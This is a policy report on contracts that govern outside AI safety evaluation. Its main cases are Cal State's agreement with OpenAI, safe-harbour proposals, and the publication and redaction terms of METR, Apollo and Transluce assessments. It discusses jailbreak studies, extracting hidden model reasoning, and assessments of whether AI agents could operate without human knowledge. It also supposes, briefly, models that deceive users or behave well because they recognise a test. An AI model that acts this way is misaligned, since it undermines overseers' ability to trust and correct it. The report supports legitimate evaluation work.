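Cal State signed its contract when the January 2024 version of OpenAI's Usage Policies was in force, so the 2025 ban on unsolicited safety testing didn't automatically apply during the first term. The university renewed the contract in May 2026. If the renewal kept the same definition of OpenAI's policies, it adopted the October 2025 version, including the ban. The renewal may have narrowed what Cal State's evaluators can do without any negotiation over research.

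The agreement bans bypassing safeguards, and it takes priority over the Usage Policies. Even if the January 2024 version of those policies was more lenient towards safety research, it wouldn't have made a jailbreak study safe.

Public accounts of the renewal are mostly about money and scale, and neither LAist nor Local News Matters describes any change to the terms for evaluation. Cal State will pay $13 million a year for three years and can cancel annually with advance notice, a spokesperson said in LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT*. The number of users rises from 500,000 to 675,000, which reduces the yearly price per user from $30 to about $19. The renewal may follow a newer template, because OpenAI updated its standard agreement effective January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes in companies' terms.

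The option to cancel gives Cal State some bargaining power. Before paying for another year, it could ask for a sentence in the contract allowing its faculty to test the product's safety. OpenAI would give up very little by agreeing, compared with losing its largest university customer.

The latest changes to the Usage Policies probably don't apply to Cal State yet. They took effect on November 20, 2026, but existing agreements continue to apply, according to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026). Under the original definition, Cal State would move to the new version when it next renewed or signed a new order form.

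### Suspension and liability

OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for violations, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). These checks would probably flag a jailbreak study that sent hundreds of requests for bomb-making instructions, and could do so before anyone at OpenAI had read about the study's purpose.

Under clause 10.1, OpenAI can then ask Cal State to suspend the professor's account, and can suspend it directly if the university doesn't act promptly. Cal State would have a strong reason to comply rather than support the professor, because OpenAI can suspend the university's access to the whole service if Cal State violates the contract and doesn't correct the violation.

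OpenAI can also act when nobody has broken the contract, if there is a "Security Emergency". This term is much broader than it sounds, covering any use that could reasonably result in a security risk, a credible risk of harm, infringement of someone's rights, or liability for OpenAI or a third party. If the chemistry test produced dangerous instructions, OpenAI could plausibly say the test met this definition. A literal but strained reading might even cover a test that revealed a real flaw and led injured users to sue OpenAI.

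The contract limits how OpenAI can respond. If it suspends the service, it must try to keep the suspension narrow, warn the university if possible, and restore access once the university has fixed the problem. OpenAI can't end the contract just because it dislikes a paper. Clause 12.2 allows either side to terminate if the other goes out of business or fails to correct a serious breach within 30 days. The professor with the nursing benchmark is therefore better protected during the contract than a researcher whose free access OpenAI can withdraw without notice.

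A jailbreak study could also expose the university to legal claims. Clause 14.2 requires Cal State, as far as the law permits, to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over use that violated the contract. Clause 15.1 protects both sides from claims for indirect losses, such as lost profits, except for breaches of clause 3.3, which includes the ban on bypassing safeguards.

The contract would usually limit Cal State's total liability to what it had paid OpenAI in the previous 12 months, or about $15 million by the end of the first term. The limit doesn't apply to third-party claims under clause 14.2 or to wilful misconduct. OpenAI could argue that a deliberate jailbreak was wilful misconduct, and Cal State could reply that careful research isn't misconduct. The university also kept its sovereign immunity, which restricts lawsuits against a state.

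OpenAI would gain little from suing a university over an academic paper, so a lawsuit seems unlikely. These clauses probably matter more when a professor asks a university lawyer to approve a study. A cautious lawyer who reads the ban on bypassing safeguards alongside the liability terms might well refuse.

### Training on a model's answers

Clause 3.3(e) forbids Cal State from using a model's answers to develop AI that competes with OpenAI's products. A campus that trained its own chatbot on ChatGPT's answers and planned to replace ChatGPT Edu with it would almost certainly break the contract.

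This clause can affect evaluators even though they rarely want to build a rival chatbot. In the chemistry test, the lab might have people mark 500 replies as safe or dangerous, then use those examples to train a small model, called a classifier, to mark the other 2,500. The contract expressly permits classifiers if the university doesn't distribute them or make them commercially available to third parties. The lab could use its classifier but might not be able to give it to another university that wanted to check the results. The lab could argue that a research classifier doesn't compete with OpenAI, but OpenAI offers a content-moderation tool that does a similar job.

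A lab might also train a small model on ChatGPT's answers to study how one model passes its faults on to another. If the lab never released the small model, that model would be hard to call a competitor. The current Usage Policies seem to support this view, because they restrict training models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI models or services".

In other ways, these policies are stricter. They cover scores, rankings and labels as well as answers, and they apply if someone later uses an evaluation's outputs to train a substitute or supplies them for that purpose. This could discourage labs from following the Princeton agent project in publishing full records of their tests, because a rival company could then train on them. Blaming the rival would be more reasonable than blaming the lab, but the policies contain no exception for public research data.

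The policies also ban attempts to extract "protected reasoning" by bypassing safeguards. This presumably means the reasoning a model produces before it answers, which OpenAI doesn't fully show to users. That reasoning could be the most useful evidence for an evaluator who suspects that a model behaves well because it has recognized a test.

### OpenAI's programmes for researchers

Researchers can also apply to OpenAI directly for up to $1,000 in credits through its Researcher Access Program. OpenAI reviews applications only in March, June, September and December, and the credits arrive four to six weeks after the decision. If OpenAI released a model just after one of these reviews, a lab that needed the credits might wait four months to test it. The credits expire after a year.

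OpenAI's *Early Access Terms*, dated December 20, 2024, offered safety researchers a way to test models, including o3-mini, before release. Early access could be valuable because the findings might arrive in time for OpenAI to fix a problem before the public used the model. But OpenAI could review the researchers' prompts and withdraw access to any feature without notice.

| | Cal State contract, January 2025 | Researcher Access Program | Early Access Terms, December 2024 |
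|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers get | ChatGPT Edu, and a small pool of API credits | Up to $1,000 in API credits for public models | API access to models before release |
| How long it lasts | 18 months, since renewed | One year, with no renewal | No fixed period |
| How OpenAI can withdraw access | Suspension for a violation or a "Security Emergency" | Suspension, with a route to appeal | Without notice |
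| Safety testing | No exception from the ban on bypassing safeguards | Invites work on misuse and red-teaming, but the Usage Policies still apply | The only permitted purpose |
| Review of papers before publication | None | None | None |

Through its Researcher Access Program, OpenAI asks for ideas on how people could misuse its models and on new approaches to red-teaming, while holding researchers to policies that forbid circumventing safeguards. If OpenAI approves a proposal for a jailbreak study, the researcher could reasonably say that the testing is no longer unsolicited, but written confirmation would be safer. Researchers who think OpenAI has warned or suspended them by mistake can appeal to the company, though that is less useful than knowing in advance what it allows.

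Still, OpenAI doesn't try to control papers through any of these terms. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, which has no date and still uses GPT-3 in an example, OpenAI welcomes research that finds weaknesses, safety problems or bias in its models. In an older copy, which another website stored in September 2024, OpenAI told researchers that they could email it to give advance notice of a publication, but didn't require them to. OpenAI has since removed that sentence and still doesn't require notice.

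In the policy, OpenAI asks researchers to report safety or security issues immediately and reserves the right to take "appropriate actions to protect our users" in response to publications about security or misuse. Those actions could mean fixing the flaw or restricting an account, so a researcher with a damaging result about misuse would have more reason to worry than one with a damaging result about accuracy.

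OpenAI's older business terms, which generally also applied to its early-access programme, required customers to keep information confidential if they should reasonably have understood that it was confidential. Researchers owned the model's answers to their questions, but unpublished technical details that OpenAI gave them could well have been confidential. Before testing an unreleased model, a lab would need to agree with OpenAI on what it could report.

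The current policies could also make it harder for universities to pool access. Any service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models now needs the company's approval, and the Cal State contract forbids transferring API keys to third parties. A public university that wanted to share its credits with evaluators at smaller colleges would probably have to ask OpenAI first. The company would then have some influence over who could test its models, even if a neutral committee gave out the credits.

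Anthropic and Google each set their own terms, and evaluators comparing several closed models have to satisfy every provider's terms. The strictest terms could limit what evaluators test on all the models, because a fair comparison puts the same questions to each one.

### Safe harbours

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed in March 2024 that AI companies give independent researchers a legal and technical safe harbour. Companies would promise not to sue people who test systems in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing flaws, and would protect their accounts from suspension. They could protect accounts by letting trusted universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers, or by giving suspended researchers a proper appeal.

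This proposal would suit public universities quite well because they already review the ethics of studies on human subjects and could review jailbreak studies in a similar way. OpenAI would then know that the person asking for bomb-making instructions had an approved research plan. But the university would need to keep this decision away from the office that manages its AI contract, because that office has an interest in pleasing the supplier.

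Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief based on a review of seven major companies' policies and enforcement, argues for protecting outside evaluators. HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws to companies, has since written a model promise, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over good-faith AI research and exempts that research, on a limited basis, from any terms of service that would interfere with it. The statement protects a researcher only if the company being tested has adopted it.

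According to OpenAI's *Terms & policies*, the company has a coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy that defines good faith in finding and reporting vulnerabilities. Its Usage Policies allow case-by-case exceptions for approved partners but contain no general exemption for good-faith research. An exception could help a university that gets one, but this arrangement lets OpenAI decide who may run hostile tests.

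A policy on vulnerabilities may also suit evaluation poorly. A company can fix a specific flaw, such as a stolen password. But if a paper finds that ChatGPT gives dangerous chemistry instructions in 2% of English conversations and 6% of Vietnamese ones, the main finding is the difference between the two rates. OpenAI could block every example in the paper without changing either rate much, and the public would still need to know about the difference.

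Even a model promise like HackerOne's leaves gaps. It covers only research reported to the company while the programme is active, and the company could end the programme before releasing its next model. It applies only to systems the company owns or controls, and can't stop a prosecutor or an injured third party from taking action. An exemption from the terms of service also might not prevent a suspension under Cal State's contract, because a "Security Emergency" can occur without anyone breaking the terms.

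A safe harbour also wouldn't provide credits, renew them or give anyone access to a model's internals. It would still help the chemistry test a lot, because the main obstacle there is permission, which a company could give at almost no cost.

### How open-records laws reveal the terms

Outsiders can check Cal State's terms because it is a public university. Its order form is marked "CONFIDENTIAL & PROPRIETARY", but CalMatters, a California news organisation, has the whole document on its website. Despite the label, the contract allows the university to disclose confidential information when the law requires it, if it first makes a reasonable effort to notify OpenAI. That notice could give OpenAI a chance to object. LAist also used public records to compare prices and reported that Cal State had paid a much better rate than other universities.

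According to the University of California's page *OpenAI* (2024), the university must issue terms of use to everyone who uses OpenAI's services under a systemwide agreement from June 2024. Campuses can edit a template for these terms, but they must log in to a procurement website to see it. The rules for an evaluator at Berkeley might therefore differ from those at Davis, and an outsider would probably need a separate request to compare them.

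Public records requests about donated hardware often produce little. In early 2015 Tom Nash used MuckRock, a website for filing and publishing records requests, to ask ten public universities for the agreements behind the NVIDIA research centres on their campuses or, in one case, a fellowship programme. The requests turned up no founding agreement at five universities and some documents at four others, and the tenth university refused.

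Texas A&M, one of the five, told Nash (2015), in *NVIDIA Research Center Agreement (Texas A&M)*, that it had no contract, memorandum or agreement with NVIDIA. After many reminders, UC Santa Barbara found only a letter announcing that NVIDIA had selected it as a research centre. Maryland sent two fellowship awards, and Michigan said it had no documents about the NVIDIA fellowships.

If a university received hardware without a contract, probably no clause restricted what its researchers could test. But a failed records search doesn't prove that no agreement existed. The University of Colorado's Boulder campus referred Nash to its Denver campus, which found one document. A department could also have an email from a donor that the central records office doesn't know about.

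A request for contracts can fail because of how it is worded. In *University and Technology Company Partnerships (University of Illinois)*, Nash (2015) asked for the university's agreements with 15 companies over about ten years. The university located hundreds of contracts and called the request unduly burdensome. When Nash narrowed it to four companies and about two years, the university reported no partnership agreements or memoranda of understanding, and invited Nash to ask for other types of agreement. Anyone seeking the terms of a compute partnership should therefore also ask for gift letters, credit awards, order forms and software licences.

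State records laws also differ. Nash (2015), in *NVIDIA CUDA Center of Excellence Documents (Tennessee)*, received nothing from the University of Tennessee because the law let it refuse requests from non-residents. Nash made a separate request to Illinois about its NVIDIA centre and received 26 pages with students' names removed for privacy. Redactions like these wouldn't hide a restriction on research, but a trade-secret exemption might, if a company persuaded the university that its access terms were commercially valuable.

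Open-records laws also help little when a professor accepts credits online, because the university may never receive a copy of the terms. They are more likely to help when a consortium has a formal agreement. A request for Michigan's NextGenAI contract, including the rules for API credits, could show whether the university's research partnership gives it the permission for safety testing that Cal State's software purchase lacks.

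## Who can review, delay or redact findings

OpenAI's contract with Cal State gives the company no say over a professor's paper. But evaluators who want more than an ordinary customer gets, such as an unreleased model or the company's safety records, usually have to show the company their findings before publishing them. The terms of this publication review range from giving the company a courtesy copy to letting it veto publication.

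### From notice to veto

| Grade of review | What the company can do | What usually happens if the company doesn't reply |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Read the findings before release | The evaluator publishes |
| Comment | Suggest corrections, which the evaluator can reject | The evaluator publishes |
| Delay for patents | Hold up publication while someone applies for a patent | The evaluator publishes at the deadline |
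| Removal of confidential information | Take out whatever the contract defines as confidential | The evaluator publishes at the deadline, if there is one |
| Approval | Decide whether the findings come out | The findings stay private |
| Veto | Stop publication by objecting | The evaluator publishes |

Approval and veto sound alike, but a company with a right of approval can block a paper just by not answering.

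Even a short delay can make an evaluation less useful. Suppose a company replaces its model every 120 days, and a lab needs 30 days to run the Vietnamese chemistry test on a new model and write up the result. If the company then has 30 days to review the paper, the lab can publish on day 60, which is 60 days before the model is replaced. A 60-day review leaves 30 days. With a 90-day review, the paper comes out on the same day as the next model, and the company can truthfully say it has replaced the model that was tested. A right to comment can do as much harm if the contract sets no deadline.

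Some findings stay relevant longer, such as Xue and colleagues' criticism of a popular benchmark for web agents, which didn't depend on any one model staying on sale.

Peer review at conferences also often takes months, but many AI researchers avoid this delay by posting a draft online first. A sponsor's review has to finish before they post the draft, so it delays the findings even when peer review doesn't.

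Publication delays for patent filings exist because most countries outside the United States won't patent an invention that someone has already published. They make little sense for most evaluations, since test results such as refusal rates can't be patented. A new technique for detecting deception inside a model might be worth patenting, so a lab could accept the delay for new techniques and refuse it for test results.

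The right to remove confidential information is the hardest to judge from its name, because its effect depends on what counts as confidential. The lab loses only some background detail if the term is limited to documents the company handed over, but the company can also remove the results if the term covers everything the lab learned through its access.

### What public universities accept

The University of California's Contract and Grant Manual treats freedom to publish as a major criterion for deciding whether a campus should take on a sponsored project. A campus can give the sponsor time to comment on a manuscript, check it for the sponsor's confidential information and ask for a patent application, but it can't give the sponsor the final decision on what its researchers publish. Campuses typically allow 60 days for this review, and sometimes 90.

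Other universities have similar limits. Stanford, which is private, allows a delay of up to 90 days. Many universities' standard contracts give a sponsor 30 days to read a manuscript, and another 30 to 60 if it wants to protect an invention. The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, has advised universities that a delay of 30 to 60 days is generally reasonable.

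Some public universities make exceptions. At the University of Washington, the Faculty Council on Research reviews proposals for classified or otherwise restricted research. A restrictive contract is sometimes possible there, but someone has to justify it to colleagues.

These policies protect evaluators from suppression better than from delay. A 60-day wait hardly matters after a five-year drug trial, but it would use up half of the model's 120 days in the example above, so an evaluator at a public university could follow every rule and still publish too late. Because the policies set only maximum delays, a university lab could ask its research office to offer the company two weeks instead.

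Universities also have to protect students, who do much of the research. A doctoral student must defend a thesis before a committee and usually has to make it public. If a sponsor could refuse to approve the main chapter, the student might not graduate.

Specialist evaluators can accept working conditions that would be awkward on a campus. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, described its confidentiality policy in February 2026. Only the researchers working on an unreleased model can see its replies, and they refer to it by a codename even when talking to someone who knows which company made it. METR also tells its staff not to use non-public information when commenting on AI companies. A doctoral student under the same rules couldn't show an adviser the model's replies unless the adviser had joined the project.

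### The export-control rule

American export controls give universities another reason to refuse a sponsor's right of approval. These controls restrict the export of certain technology, and showing controlled technology to a foreign student in the United States generally counts as an export to the student's country, with exceptions for groups such as permanent residents. Many computer science graduate students come from abroad, so the rule could affect a large share of a lab's staff.

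Most university research is exempt from export controls as fundamental research, under a policy that dates to a 1985 directive from President Reagan. Under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, research results are exempt if the researchers intend to publish them and haven't accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

The regulations allow a sponsor to check a paper for patent rights, if this delays publication only temporarily. A sponsor can also check that the paper doesn't accidentally reveal proprietary information the sponsor gave the researchers. A right to approve the findings goes beyond both checks, so a project can lose its exemption by accepting it. The State Department's rules on military technology contain a similar exemption, which a project can lose if the university or its researchers accept other restrictions on publication.

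If the lab running the Vietnamese chemistry test lets the developer approve its paper and so loses the exemption, the project wouldn't automatically become illegal, but the university would have to check whether the lab was handling anything on the government's export control lists. A refusal rate almost certainly isn't on those lists, but a correct, detailed reply about making a nerve agent might be. A student from Vietnam, who might be the best person to score the replies, could then need an export licence to read them.

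An informal promise could have the same effect. A professor who agrees by email not to publish without a developer's consent may have accepted a restriction that the university's export office doesn't know about.

The exemption is also limited to what the researchers produce. Confidential details that a company gives them about how a model works remain subject to export controls, even when the researchers are completely free to publish their own results. An evaluation inside an AI company would probably need an export review for this reason alone.

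### Agreements that bypass the research office

Gifts, credits and campus licences often do bypass the office that enforces these publication policies, as Cal State's software purchase probably did.

University policy can still apply to these agreements. The University of California's 1999 principles on rights to future research results cover agreements with external parties in general, not just sponsored research. A gift is supposed to come without contractual obligations to the donor, so if a donor wants to approve papers, the university should normally treat the money or hardware as a sponsored award. However, someone has to notice the condition first, and a fundraiser might mistake it for politeness if a letter offering $200,000 of hardware asks for "an opportunity to review the results".

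There is little evidence that companies use purchases or credits to get a veto over findings without the research office noticing. The lack of permission for safety testing is a bigger problem. A research office might have asked OpenAI to let faculty try to bypass the model's safeguards, but a procurement officer buying a chatbot for half a million people had little reason to think of asking.

The biggest gap is probably in the terms that professors accept online for themselves. A confidentiality clause in those terms can keep a result out of a paper even if it doesn't mention publication review.

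### Approval rights in OpenAI's contracts

Companies have published much more about their agreements with specialist evaluators than about comparable work with public universities. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outsiders who test models before release. One contract allowed assessors to use their work for non-commercial research and academic publication, but required them to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing or disclosing anything.

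OpenAI said it reviewed these publications to protect confidential information and make sure the facts were right. Both aims are reasonable, but the clause doesn't limit OpenAI's review to them or set a deadline for its answer.

The contract also defines confidential information very broadly, to include unreleased models, their outputs and any work that the assessor creates by using them. If a lab tests an early version of a model and gets dangerous chemistry instructions in 2% of English conversations and 6% of Vietnamese ones, both percentages are confidential. They apparently stay confidential even if OpenAI then releases a safer version, because the public never got the version that the lab tested.

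The contract's terms were also confidential, so an assessor might not have been able to explain why a report left something out. OpenAI reduced this problem by publishing the excerpts.

Another, more lenient excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial work without approval if the results come from a version generally available to the public. It also ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets. A university lab could therefore avoid most of these restrictions by waiting for the release and running the $150 chemistry test through an ordinary account, but then it could not warn people before they started using the model.

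Approval rights didn't stop METR and the security company Irregular from publishing assessments of GPT-5 after OpenAI had reviewed them, or Apollo Research from doing the same with o1. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how many reports were never published, or how many assessors softened a draft before submitting it. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

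### METR's report on four companies

METR obtained better terms in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.

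METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date. It then made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

METR let any company leave without the public finding out, as long as it left before approving the release of any of its information. The four companies in the report all stayed. If a fifth had joined and then left after seeing an alarming private report, readers wouldn't know. This option may have been necessary to persuade companies to take part, but it makes the published results harder to interpret, because a company with bad results had the most reason to leave.

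The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned these changes only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement. It did not note the removal of some interesting details that supported its main claims.

METR wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with the companies, and that this affected the project's design and some smaller decisions. It objected to relatively few redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. It sometimes held back an unflattering claim because the claim "was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment.

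METR listed its decision to cut weak and irrelevant claims about the companies among the effects of its relationships with them. This suggests that it might have kept some of those claims if it hadn't needed the companies' cooperation, although a careful editor might cut such claims about anyone. METR's own account is much better evidence of self-censorship than a critic's guess. METR also stood by its conclusions, and nothing in its account suggests that it hid a serious danger.

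Its reluctance to compare companies may have harmed the public more than the missing claims did. Someone choosing between two chatbots, or a regulator deciding which company to inspect, needs to know which one did worse. University researchers routinely make such comparisons. The Princeton project, for example, ranked agents built on different companies' models.

METR's position partly resembles that of a professor who uses donated credits. METR says on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering.

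### Anthropic's redactions

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access like that of its employees. Anthropic promised in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members received company equipment and a workspace, and that Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

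Five days after the announcement, METR published a review carried out under older, stricter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part of it. The company did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing its comments but did not change their conclusions. This is a good sign, though an unused veto can still influence a draft because the reviewers know about it as they write.

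METR published two more reports on November 5. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from them, and METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

These terms didn't stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

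METR could also reveal a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public report in August said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR needed access to the private version to tell readers how close to two the estimate was.

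According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even so, Brinsa reports that METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

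For a university researcher, this would be a serious loss. Other scientists can check a paper without having to trust its author if they have its data and methods. With most of the best evidence missing, they have to decide whether to trust METR.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy for managing AI risks, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but gave the same reason for them and argued that the details were commercially sensitive. Anthropic had also said in its October announcement that some safety information could help malicious actors.

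These reasons are plausible because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help a rival, and a faster race could make AI more dangerous. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping its methods secret, and outsiders who can't see the redacted evidence can't tell how much of it needed to stay private.

Outside evaluators can provide a partial check on redactions if they can read the full text. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR read the unredacted report and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope. An evaluator with this access can tell the public if a redaction was unnecessary, which is more useful than reporting only that something is missing.

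### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026) announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The agreements' terms are mostly better for evaluators than the approval clause OpenAI published a year earlier.

Apollo Research is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months and plans to publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo calls the right to discuss the limits on its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

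Apollo has a harder time publishing what it learns in conversation. Suppose an engineer mentions that a system for monitoring AI agents was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say that the company refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule makes some sense because an engineer may misremember or exaggerate, but it also gives OpenAI a lot of control over facts that nobody wrote down.

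Transluce's agreement has a more serious restriction. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish any results about it, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. If the internal model deceived its users far more often than the public one, Transluce could tell OpenAI but not the public. OpenAI could then fix the model or keep using it internally.

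Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can see it in advance and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also report which access requests OpenAI declined and describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the standard for third-party evaluations. Transluce isn't taking payment, but OpenAI is covering the computing costs.

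OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the complete findings. The committee can act on evidence that the public can't see, and Transluce can bring it disputes over redactions. This helps, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's own governance.

METR and OpenAI plan two assessments, one on the alignment of models and one on how OpenAI monitors them. In the first, METR would set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the agreements overall, but argues that they give less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

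NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that other safety researchers had the same complaint. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

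The rule about conversations matters more since October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

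### What a public university could sign

A public university with rules like the University of California's could accept some of these terms, though its lawyers would need to see the full contract.

| Term | Where it appears | Could the university sign? |
|---|---|---|
| One week's notice of a draft, with no right of approval | METR's report on four companies, May 2026 | Yes |
| A company can leave without the public finding out | METR's report on four companies, May 2026 | Only if researchers could still publish their own results |
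| Redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo Research and OpenAI, November 2026 | Possibly, with a narrow definition and a deadline |
| Redaction of any non-public information | METR and Anthropic, November 2026 | Probably not |
| No published results about internal-only models | Transluce and OpenAI, November 2026 | No, unless it left those models out of the project |
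| Written approval before publication | OpenAI's contracts, as printed in November 2025 | No |
| A veto over the whole review | Jurkovic and colleagues' review for METR, October 2026 | No |

Read literally, the right to redact "any non-public information" would let a company remove the main finding, because a researcher's results are non-public until the researcher publishes them. The export-control exemption allows a sponsor to protect proprietary information that it gave the researchers, but not to decide which findings they can publish.

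A university could propose narrower wording that would let the company remove only information it had supplied and marked as confidential, and give it 14 days to do so. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends giving developers a narrow right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and says whether any redaction was material to the conclusions.

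A company might reasonably object that people who work in its offices learn many things that nobody has marked as confidential. They might overhear a product's launch date or see the size of a computing cluster on a screen. The contract could list such subjects in advance, so that the company could protect them without gaining control over the test results.

Professors can also take part without the university signing anything. Most universities let faculty consult for outside organisations, often for about a day a week, so a professor could join an evaluator's team and accept its confidentiality rules personally. The university's right to publish wouldn't protect that work, and the professor's students probably couldn't use it in their theses.

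Some public universities have separate units for restricted research. The Georgia Tech Research Institute, for example, does classified work for the military, so it already has secure facilities and staff who are used to limits on publication. A unit like this could probably accept terms that an ordinary computer science department would refuse. But its researchers generally don't have tenure, so they might have less protection if an AI company disliked their findings.

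## What earlier industry contracts did to university research

Drug companies have been paying universities to test their products for much longer than AI companies have, so there is far better evidence from medicine of how this kind of funding affects research. Public universities have also had to release their contracts with food, farming and energy companies. These older cases include a few blocked papers, many more delays, and some bitter quarrels in which nobody blocked a paper.

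### Sponsored drug trials

In 2017, Lundh and colleagues pooled much of the medical evidence in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, written for Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews health research. It covers 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together the papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

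The company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rated the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second. Only four papers compared findings about harm, too few to show whether the two groups differed.

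Nobody assigns sponsors to trials at random, so these ratios alone can't show that the money changed the results. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* lists four explanations that Lexchin and colleagues suggested in 2003. Companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs they expect to do well. Their research may be of poor quality, they may compare their drug with an unequal dose of a rival's drug, or they may leave more trials unpublished.

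Cochrane found that sponsored studies were similar to other studies on most standard measures of quality. They were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. A reviewer who checked a sponsored trial for the usual mistakes would therefore often find none.

The choice of dose is harder for a reviewer to spot. A patient on a full dose of the sponsor's painkiller will probably feel better than one on half a dose of a rival's. Even if every number in the paper is correct, a doctor who reads it could prescribe the worse drug. Rochon and colleagues found that in trials with unequal doses, the sponsor's drug usually had the higher one.

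More recent figures fit the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with both industry and other funding. *Randomised trials in context* describes an analysis of 546 registered drug trials. Outcomes were favourable in 85% of trials with an industry sponsor, 72% of those with a non-profit sponsor and 50% of those with a government sponsor. Among the non-profit trials, outcomes were favourable in 85% of those to which a company had contributed and 62% of the others.

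Some of this gap may arise without bias. A company that has already spent years on a drug won't usually pay for a large trial unless it expects success, while a government agency may fund a trial because nobody knows the answer. But head-to-head trials of statins, which lower cholesterol, have tended to favour whichever company paid, and two rival companies can't both have the better drug. Differences in dose may account for much of that pattern.

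Cochrane's reviewers conclude that sponsorship by the manufacturer "leads to" more favourable results. Their data don't fully support this causal claim, because a habit of funding likely winners would produce a similar ratio. But that habit would not easily explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often than those of other studies did, since picking a good drug doesn't make anyone misdescribe the data.

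### Delay and secrecy

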